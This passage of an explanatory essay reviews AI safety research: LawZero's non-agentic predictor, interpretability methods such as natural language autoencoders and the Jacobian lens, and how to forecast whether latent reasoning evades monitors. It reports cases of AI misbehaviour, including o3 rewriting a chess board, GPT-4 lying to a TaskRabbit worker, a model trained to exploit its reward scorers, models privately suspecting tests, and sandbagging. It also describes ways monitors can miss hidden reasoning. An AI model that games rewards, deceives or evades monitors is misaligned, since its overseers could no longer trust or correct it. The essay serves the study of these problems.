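A guardrail that blocks anything above 5 per cent lets the process go ahead at the mistaken figure of 1.1 per cent, though it would have stopped it at the correct figure of 28 per cent. Sampling theories from the network is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the missing theory comes up only about once in a thousand samples. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The mountains already found can suggest where to look, but the only way to be sure of finding them all is to visit every spot.

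The main proposed remedy is to make the system consider every theory people have already put forward, so that it misses only theories that humans have also missed. That would be a real improvement over a network that silently drops a known danger. It helps least with inventions nobody has thought about before, where a very capable system would be most useful.

Even at the optimum, a question has a single correct answer only under two further conditions. It must not assume something to which the system assigns zero probability, because the correct probability is then undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. The answer must also not affect the outcome. A forecast that a candidate will win may help the candidate to win, so several forecasts could each come true. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking about a hypothetical world in which nobody acts on the answer. But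 somebody still has to decide which answers to release in the real world. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this leaves the choice among self-fulfilling predictions to the program around the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to handle, and that no one had yet shown how to scale them up.

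### LawZero's result of 2026

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It had $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. A year later, LawZero researchers published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which addresses Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's worry that goals might emerge even in systems that only answer questions.

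The argument relies on a property called consequence invariance. During training, the predictor never receives a reward or penalty for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that this removes the feedback that could otherwise teach it to manipulate people. The paper then argues in four steps:

1. To cause serious harm despite a guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.
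2. Such coordinated patterns are rare among the networks from which training might start.
3. Training gives no direct push towards them, because it ignores the consequences of answers.
4. So, under stated assumptions about how training proceeds, it is unlikely to produce a predictor whose guarded use carries more than a set amount of remaining harm.

The result depends heavily on the second step, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If a dangerous predictor had to understate the harm on 50 questions, and each error had an independent chance of one half, all 50 would occur together about once in 10¹⁵ cases. But if a single misunderstanding could produce all 50 errors, and it had a 1 per cent chance of arising, the probability would be at least 1 per cent. Errors in neural networks often have common causes, so the result needs evidence that the harmful patterns are as rare as the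 paper argues.

Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* described agentic predictors as an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. This is a counting argument like the ones about scheming, except that it concludes the dangerous outcome is unlikely. Belrose and Pope's objection applies here too, since a small share of the possibilities is weak evidence without an account of where training leads. LawZero gives part of that account by specifying what training leaves unrewarded, which makes its case stronger than a count alone.

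Consequence invariance also depends on what the developer does outside the training run. Suppose a company trains five predictors and keeps the one whose answers brought in the most business. Feedback about consequences has then influenced which predictor is kept, even though no training step used it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* reports that Bengio and his colleagues ask developers to base any such selection on criteria that are written down in advance and open to audit.

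LawZero says the result covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agentic systems that contain the predictor. A missed theory about a chemical leak could be one of these honest mistakes. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions. In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia that it called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026), so the evidence for the full design was still mostly mathematical.

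### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues explain how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, adds the resulting observations to the next question, and repeats. The predictor need not change. It still keeps no memory between questions and only estimates probabilities, but the loop around it adds a goal, a memory and a way to act.

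The old argument about power then applies to the loop. Suppose the user asks which plan is most likely to keep a factory running for ten years. Even if it has no desire for power, an honest predictor might favour plans that prevent anyone from switching the factory off, because such plans are more likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues warn that requests for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even without a reward function.

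As a defence, Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the system examine each question and answer, and withholding the answer if the probability of harm is too high. A predictor that works as intended would be useful here because it would report the dangers of a plan when asked, whereas a scheming agent might hide them. Danger remains if the system misses a relevant theory or if people remove or ignore the check, and Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot stop people from doing so.

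The architecture therefore guarantees less than the word "non-agentic" suggests. It ensures that the predictor carries no memory from one question to the next, and the training procedure ensures that the predictor is not rewarded for the consequences of its answers. Accurate warnings still depend on successful training, and the system remains without a goal only if whoever writes the surrounding program does not give it one. Even the system's supporters may not keep to this. LawZero describes agentic extensions as the direction of its current research, though it would leave actions to separate code that people can audit, with a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so a predictor that falls behind the leading agents could no longer guard them, which may be where it is needed most.

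## Whether findings about today's networks carry over to new ones

The safety of all these designs depends partly on what a network has learned, and developers could check this directly if they could read the network's internal vectors. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. Researchers developed many of its current methods on Transformers. If networks of different designs learn much the same things, those methods should also work on architectures nobody has built yet.

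### Two hypotheses about convergence

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks that they called deliberately speculative. The first is that networks consist of meaningful features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input). The second is that weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

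"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved lines at a particular angle, as its best example of universality. The researchers understood the curve detectors in one image network well enough to imitate them by setting every weight by hand, and they found similar detectors in three other image networks with different architectures. They still called their evidence for universality anecdotal, because it covered only a couple of simple features. A proper test, they wrote, would show that the same feature forms in many models and that the weights leading to it have the same structure in each. Correlated responses are not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures even though they are different features.

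*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways. For instance, if a language model places "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck", a vision model will tend to do the same with pictures of them. The paper suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

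*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which criticises this idea, sets out what such a model would contain. For any two events a and b, it would encode their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

Suppose rain and thunder each occur on 10 per cent of days, and both occur on 5 per cent. If they were independent, both would occur on only 1 per cent of days. They occur together five times as often as that, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. In an ideal network, the dot product of the vectors for rain and thunder (the sum of the products of their matching entries) would equal this number. The PMI depends only on how often rain and thunder occur, separately and together, so it is the same whether or not the network is a Transformer.

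*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formulates the hypothesis as a universal claim that any method of learning representations will converge on the same one, up to some transformation. This would help with prediction because the claim covers designs that nobody has thought of yet. The transformation could be a rotation of all of a network's vectors together, which changes the numbers in them but leaves every dot product the same. So even if the hypothesis is true, a detector fitted to one network would not work on another. Researchers would have to fit it again, but they could expect the same procedure to find the same concepts.

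Shared circuits would be more useful than shared features alone, because a network could have the same features as its predecessors but use them differently. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats the universality of features and of circuits as separate questions. Olah and his co-authors imagined that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. They thought that if it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

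### Doubts about the evidence

A common way to compare two networks is to take an item, list its nearest neighbours in each network, and count how many appear on both lists. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better performance goes with greater similarity only under this measure. Two networks can place the same items close together and still differ considerably in their overall arrangement, so this is a much weaker result than general convergence.

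Chance may also account for some of the similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the challenge is that the apparent alignment may partly reflect a growing number of possible spurious correlations. That paper adds a philosophical objection, that alignment measures cannot establish what a vector represents. A similar problem matters for safety. A feature that responds to lies in every test may represent lying, or it may represent anything untrue, including fiction. A developer would want to know which before using it to detect lies.

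*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations align but rejects the claim that they converge on reality. It argues that they cannot converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. Accepting this argument would change little for interpretability researchers, because their methods need networks to resemble one another, whether or not they also resemble the world.

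A more damaging objection comes from *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), which studies small Transformers on a bracket-matching task. Many different settings of the weights solve the task perfectly and produce a wide range of attention patterns, so inspecting a single component may lead to the wrong conclusion about how the network works. Larger networks have at least as many solutions, since extra layers can pass their input along unchanged. The proof shows that these solutions exist but not which of them training will find, the same gap that weakened the counting arguments about goals. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a circuit found in one network will appear in the next.

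### Transformer methods on recurrent networks

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested the matter directly. They took methods designed for Transformers and applied them to Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures that predict text about as well as Transformers of equal size. They tried three:

- Contrastive activation addition changes a model's behaviour. Researchers record its activations on contrasting prompts, average the difference, and add the resulting vector while the model runs.
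- The tuned lens reads a model's provisional answer. It fits a linear map at each layer that predicts the final output from the vector at that point.
- To test whether they could recover latent knowledge, Paulo and his co-authors fine-tuned models to produce false outputs under certain conditions, then looked for the truth in their activations.

Most of the techniques worked, and some worked better after the team adapted them to the compressed state in which a recurrent network stores what it has read.

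*Towards Universality* (2024) examines whether Transformers and Mamba share features and circuits. This is a harder question than whether the same tools work on both, since the tools could work even if the features and circuits differed. Much of the earlier research the paper discusses compared more similar networks, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting weights.

The result from Paulo and colleagues is encouraging, but it covers only one way a future system might differ, which is its architecture. Mamba and RWKV are not Transformers, but they learn from the same kind of text and are also trained to predict the next token. A model that reasons in its vectors could differ in training as well, if rewards for correct answers had shaped those vectors over many steps. DiffusionGemma, whose intermediate states researchers could mostly explain, is a more recent success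 with a new design, but it too started from a model trained on text.

Which method transfers also matters. Later work on Transformers found that when a model has to work through intermediate steps to reach an answer, the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the steps. Monitoring would mostly require seeing those steps, so a tuned lens that works the same way on Mamba would still leave out much of what is needed.

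### Translating vectors into text

Two methods from Anthropic in 2026 do better at showing the steps. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector and writes a description of it in words. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

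error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original vector and ĥ the reconstruction. The team reports the share of the variation between vectors that the reconstruction recovers. Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions included things that models had not written. In a version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the method found signs that the model suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote down any such suspicion. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations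 about designing evaluations.

The team also checked whether the descriptions captured something the model used. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then edited the description of one activation to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the edit back into a vector, and added it to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

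The descriptions are unreliable in detail. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description included a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens. What the descriptions reveal also depends on the layer. The team audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers. An autoencoder fitted just before the middle of the network revealed this motive, but autoencoders fitted two-thirds of the way through did not, though their descriptions included some of the resulting habits.

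The error formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They then looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

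### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Wes Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for vectors that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, asks how a small change to a vector at layer ℓ would alter the vectors at the final layer, and averages the answer over a thousand prompts:

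J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from what the model is about to write in any one prompt.

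Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, the answer changed to 6. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

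Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that these word vectors describe the J-space. It never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations, so it might seem too small to matter. To find out, they split the vector for a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest, then swapped each part separately for that of another concept. The table shows how often the swap changed the model's answer as intended. (In the naming test, it was enough for the new item to reach the model's five most probable words.)

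| Task | Share of the concept vector in the J-space | Swap only the J-space part | Swap only the rest | Swap the rest, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item it was told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a question with an unstated middle step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The model therefore relied mainly on the small, word-like part in these tasks. Other tasks hardly used it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Anthropic reports that with the J-space blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Outside Anthropic, Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, as described in *External commentary on Verbalizable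 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### Whether latent reasoning would stay readable

The monitoring argument relied on the assumption that people cannot read reasoning that a model keeps in its vectors. That assumption now looks too strong for short stretches of reasoning in today's Transformers. The J-space is also present in models that have only learned to predict text, before any chatbot training. If a company converted such a model to latent reasoning, its internal steps would probably start out close to words. The converted model could presumably still write, so researchers could also train a natural language autoencoder from copies of it.

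The effect of further training is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model's working concepts may be word-like because it can only produce words. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual component. By the same logic, if a model takes a thousand latent steps before it writes anything, those steps are less likely to stay close to words, especially if training rewards only the final answer. This is an inference from their explanation, which they offer tentatively. They also consider that word-like concepts may come from reading text as much as from writing it.

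The Jacobian lens would be less reliable on long chains of passes. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers, possibly because a single averaged matrix is a poor approximation so far from the model's output. In a 60-layer model, those layers are at least 40 from the end. If the same model ran a thousand passes in a chain, the first steps would be nearly 60,000 layers from the end. Researchers could instead treat each pass as if it were the last and read off the nearest words, but this works only if the model's state is still word-like at the end of each pass, which is the point in doubt.

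Natural language autoencoders write about 500 tokens for each vector, so describing one vector from each of a thousand latent steps would take half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find the method impractical to run on more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. The lens takes much less compute, needing one matrix multiplication per layer, and a developer could use it to choose which vectors to describe in full with an autoencoder.

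Both methods may miss what a monitor most needs to find. The lens shows only concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and a less familiar idea might not appear at all. Routine processing can bypass the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might do the same if training had reinforced it enough. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly suggest that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools could detect it.

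Latent reasoning could be readable, but its readability would depend on training as well as architecture. It could become less readable from one version of a model to the next even if the architecture stayed the same.

### Shared features and different goals

Even a strong form of universality would be of little help in predicting what a new system will try to do. An agent that collects coins and an agent that avoids them both need to recognise coins, and the features they use to do so could be identical. The evidence for universality in *Zoom In* came from simple visual features, which are useful to almost any network that processes images. Networks are much less likely to converge on the same goals, because the same knowledge can serve many different goals.

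In Anthropic's experiments, Claude already had a J-space without any particular point of view before further training. That training gave Claude an assistant's point of view, so that safety concerns, for instance, appeared in its J-space while it was still reading a user's message. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a limited set of learned features. It found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but missed the motive that connected them. An auditor who checked only that the usual features were present would have learned nothing about that motive.

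Scale is a further obstacle, because the first examples of a new architecture are usually small. Within Anthropic's models, greater size seems to have helped. Swapping the unstated middle step changed the answer as intended in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But these are all large production models, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether much smaller ones have a comparable J-space. A small latent-reasoning model might be hard to read because it has not yet developed one, which would make researchers too pessimistic about larger versions. Or it might be easy to read only because it cannot yet do much in its vectors. Networks have changed in kind as they have grown, so success in reading a small model would not show that larger versions can be read too.

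## What evidence a claim about a future architecture needs

A researcher who can interpret a small network of a new design still has to argue that a larger one will be interpretable. Other people can check that argument before anyone can test its conclusion. The standards for checking it come from studies of old AI forecasts, from aircraft and railway engineering, and from a dispute over experiments on language models.

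### How earlier predictions fared

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorts predictions into four types. The examples in the table come from debates over future architectures.

| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | Something will happen, usually by a date | Most leading models will reason in vectors within five years |
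| Scenario | If one thing happens, another will follow | If models reason in vectors, monitors will miss their plans |
| Plan | Anyone who follows this plan will reach the goal | A predictor trained without goals will be safe |
| Issue or metastatement | An approach has a problem, or something holds across the field | Capable agents of any design will seek power |

Forecasters' methods include causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical argument, and the judgement of experts or non-experts. A causal model derives the outcome from facts about how something works, as in the argument that a 60-layer Transformer needs at least ten passes for a 600-step problem. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, as in the estimate that depth doubles every three to four years. The outside view predicts a new case by grouping it with similar past cases.

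Experts have a poor record of predicting when AI will arrive. Armstrong and his co-authors used a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, but AI forecasters get almost no such feedback.

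Credentials and a careful plan are not enough to make a forecast reliable. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, Minsky and his three co-organisers expected significant progress in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. They had built machines and divided the problem sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues think this forecast would have seemed the most reliable of its time, but it was badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade.

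Forecasters are also poor judges of their own success. Nine volunteers assessed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and found about 42 per cent true or weakly true, a result that Armstrong and his co-authors consider impressive. An assessment that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. A forecaster who says in advance what would count as failure has less room to misjudge the result.

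The paper's main advice is to find the most reasonable falsifiable version of an argument and then look for unstated assumptions. In the case of Omohundro's drives, Armstrong and his co-authors consider it nearly certain that an AI of generic design *could* develop them. The claim that it very likely *would* needs further assumptions. One is that such an AI would differ from the many people who do not try to become more rational or more powerful. Another is that it would gain more from being harder to exploit as a strict utility maximiser than it would risk by ruthlessly sacrificing whatever its utility function leaves out. Stating these assumptions lets a critic say which one is wrong.

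They suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth of computing hardware, is robust under this test because it is hard to think of a plausible event that would have broken it while technological civilisation continued. The slow growth of opaque serial depth is less robust, because depth would have jumped if someone had discovered in 2020 that looping a large model ten times was cheap and useful. Extrapolating this trend therefore depends on developers keeping roughly the same architecture, which is often the point in dispute.

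### Safety cases

Armstrong and his co-authors ask how much to believe a prediction. A developer about to release a system has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, and several industries require a safety case for such decisions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines one for AI as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting over a stated period. "Unlikely" means an estimated probability below a set threshold, such as 0.1 per cent, and worse outcomes should have lower thresholds.

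The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and defends any assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the weights. The developer then divides the system into parts, estimates the risk from each part alone, and finally considers how the parts might cause harm together. Four kinds of argument can support the estimates:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
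- Control: it could do so if unrestricted, but the restrictions and monitoring around it prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: it could get past the restrictions, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

Clymer and his co-authors expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. A change of architecture would affect some of the four kinds of argument more than others. An inability argument can survive a new design as long as the model remains too weak to do serious harm. A control argument that relies on reading the chain of thought fails once the model can plan at length without writing its reasoning down. This would be a considerable loss, because arguments from externalised reasoning are among the top three of the sixteen example arguments that the paper rates for practicality, strength and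 ability to scale.

A known weakness of safety cases is that evaluators may not notice a danger the developer left out. After an inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a risk case for the evaluator to read alongside the developer's safety case.

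A forecaster can take the safety case for a current model and mark each step that would fail if the architecture changed. A claim such as "latent reasoning is dangerous" then means, more precisely, that latent reasoning would remove particular steps and that developers have nothing equally strong to replace them. Nobody can write a full safety case for an architecture that does not exist, since there is no system or setting to describe.

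### Why testing is not enough

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) approach AI from the engineering of critical computer systems. They use "assurance" to mean the process of justifying a claim that a system will cause a given harm very rarely, perhaps no more than once in a million uses. Testing alone can seldom support such a claim. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure, under conditions that match real use.

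Engineers of critical systems often aim for less than one failure in a billion uses, and they combine testing with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby believe such understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning, because the system's inner workings come from training on examples and are opaque. They would instead rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means.

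This suggests that anyone forecasting the effects of a new architecture should ask how much each safeguard relies on the model's internal workings. A program that blocks bank transfers above a fixed limit works equally well whether a Transformer or a recurrent network requests the transfer. A chain-of-thought monitor, by contrast, relies on the model writing down its plans. But simple guards like the transfer limit cannot replace such monitors everywhere. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard often needs AI to perceive its surroundings, and no simple program can recognise sabotaged research.

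Engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason an argument could fail even though its evidence is true. Suppose a developer argues that a latent-reasoning model is safe because a monitor caught 98 per cent of its attempts at sabotage in tests. The figure could be correct and the conclusion still wrong if the model deliberately performed badly, or if customers can run it with more latent steps than the testers did. The developer can investigate the first defeater by training the model to do its best at the test, and the second by repeating the test at the highest number of steps. A general worry that something unforeseen might go wrong is not a defeater, because it applies to every system and gives the developer nothing specific to investigate.

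### The comparison with ape language

Forecasts about future systems often start from experiments on current ones, so they inherit any weaknesses in those experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar feats. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped for. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

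Summerfield and his co-authors, all at the UK AI Security Institute, make four criticisms of the scheming research, though they say not every study deserves all four.

Critics object to relying on anecdotes as evidence. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

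Many studies also lack a hypothesis and a control condition. In an experiment on cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. Summerfield and his co-authors accept this as hacking, but the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when these may just have been bad moves.

Their third complaint is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so people can treat an alarming story as evidence. People see a threat when a model hesitates between finishing its task and shutting down, but they wouldn't worry about a model that was told to recommend one dessert and might hesitate in the same way after learning that another was better.

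Finally, they criticise language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models without showing that the models have them. A network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, a model can recognise transcripts of tests without knowing when it is being tested itself.

Summerfield and colleagues also answer objections they expect. They concede that chimpanzees did not become more capable every few months, and that early publication is sometimes justified. They answer the objection that a capacity for scheming is dangerous whether or not a model tends to use it by saying that people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This answer is weak when users are malicious or instructions conflict. One reader of the paper replied that researchers cannot always foresee how the press will use their results and do not deserve all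 the blame for exaggeration. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) largely accepts the criticisms, especially that the experiments do not resemble real use, but holds that the findings still seem to point to worrying behaviour.

The criticisms apply fully to claims about frequency and to comparisons between designs, but less to a claim that something is possible, since one clear example can establish that. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show how easily a comparison between designs could go wrong. They scored the same set of model responses with different AI judges and scoring rules, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. If one laboratory reported 4 per cent for a Transformer and another reported 12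 per cent for a looped model, the difference might be entirely due to the judges.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a stated setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably causes a relevant effect in plausible use. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, and comes from changing the suspected cause and ruling out other explanations. They suggest behavioural evidence can justify monitoring and further study, and functional evidence strengthens the case for restrictions. They would expect causal evidence in a safety case that has to hold when conditions change. A new architecture is a large change in conditions, so a forecaster who extrapolates from today's models needs to know what causes the behaviour in them.

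### Six requirements

These standards suggest six things that a claim about a future architecture should state:

1. The class of systems it covers. "Any design" is acceptable only if the argument applies to any design. Otherwise the claim should specify the architecture and whatever it assumes about training.
2. A property that people can measure, together with the method. Two teams who disagree about the forecast should be able to agree on the measurement.
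3. A mechanism that links the design to the property. Without one, nobody can tell which differences between old and new systems matter.
4. A test on an architecture that played no part in forming the claim. A theory built to explain Transformers will fit Transformers, so their behaviour is weak support for it.
5. The most important defeaters, and how someone could check each one.
6. A probability and a date. The conditional claim and the adoption forecast need separate probabilities.

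A claim that doesn't meet all of these requirements may still be worth making. Minsky and Papert's theorem about connected figures had a class, a property and a mechanism, and it needed no probability because it was proved. Their guess about networks with more layers had a vague class, no mechanism and no date. The requirements matter most when someone wants other people to act on a forecast.

### A vague sentence made testable

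The claim that "future AIs will think in ways we cannot read" is almost impossible to refute. If a doubter points to a model that still writes out its reasoning, a believer can reply that the model is not yet advanced enough or that its real thinking happens elsewhere. In one sense the claim is already true, since nobody can read everything that happens in a single forward pass.

"Future AIs" could become language models whose opaque serial depth is at least ten times that of the best comparable model that reasons in text. "Cannot read" could become a monitor's rate of success at catching sabotage. The threshold and probabilities below are illustrations, but the rewritten claim has the right form:

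> This forecast compares pairs of language models with about the same overall capability, in which one reasons in text and the other has at least ten times its opaque serial depth. Both receive equal training to carry out hidden sabotage, and a monitor that may use any available interpretability tool tries to catch them. If four such pairs exist by the end of 2029, there is a 60 per cent chance that the monitor's detection rate will be at least 20 percentage points lower for the deeper models, on average over the first four pairs tested.

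Every monitor must also have the same false-alarm rate on honest runs, say 1 per cent, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every attempt. An average gap below 20 percentage points would refute the claim. With 200 attempts per model and detection rates near 80 and 60 per cent, chance could move the measured gap by about 9 points in either direction for one pair, and by about 4 for the average over four pairs. A measured average of 18 points would therefore be too close to 20 to settle much, but 5 points would clearly refute the claim.

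The comparison needs equally capable models. Otherwise, a gap between them could reflect a difference in capability instead of design, as with Astra and Sol. Matching the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, would remove much of this problem.

A deeper model's reasoning might be harder to read because the model can finish more of a plan before it has to write anything. But a measured gap between deeper models and ordinary Transformers could have other causes. Researchers developed most interpretability tools on ordinary Transformers, so the gap might exist only because the tools haven't been adapted to deeper models. Someone could check this by giving a team a year to adapt the tools and then repeating the test. The deeper models might also have had more reinforcement learning, which can make reasoning harder to read in any architecture.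 Developers would have to disclose enough about training to rule this out.

The argument about depth was based on Transformers and latent chains of thought, so a text diffusion model is a reasonable test of it outside those cases. DiffusionGemma belongs to the deeper class if its vectors count as unreadable, yet it was about as easy to monitor as the matching Gemma model in two kinds of test. This is only weak evidence against the rewritten claim, because the tests did not involve sabotage and nobody had trained the model to evade a monitor.

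Whether developers will adopt such models is a separate forecast. Someone might give a 25 per cent chance that at least one of the three most capable public models will belong to the deeper class by the end of 2029. If the adopted models resemble those in the test, the probability of both is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. A critic can dispute either probability, or the threshold of 20 points, without arguing about what "thinking" means.

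### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders cannot run this test on the most advanced models, because developers rarely publish their architectures and may never release the relevant prototypes. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research asks developers for three kinds of information.

Developers would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. The reports would include internal prototypes, since a bad design is easier to abandon early. Developers could express depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, and a third party could verify the figure by interviewing staff without seeing the architecture. Developers should also say whether agents exchange information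 as vectors, because these exchanges could be hard to monitor even if they hardly increase depth.

Instead of depth, or alongside it, developers could report whether a new method raises a model's ability without a chain of thought more than its overall ability. Suppose every 10-point rise in overall ECI in past models came with a 6-point rise in the score without written reasoning. If a new design raises overall ECI by 5 points, the trend predicts a 3-point rise in that score. A 9-point rise would suggest that the design particularly favours hidden reasoning.

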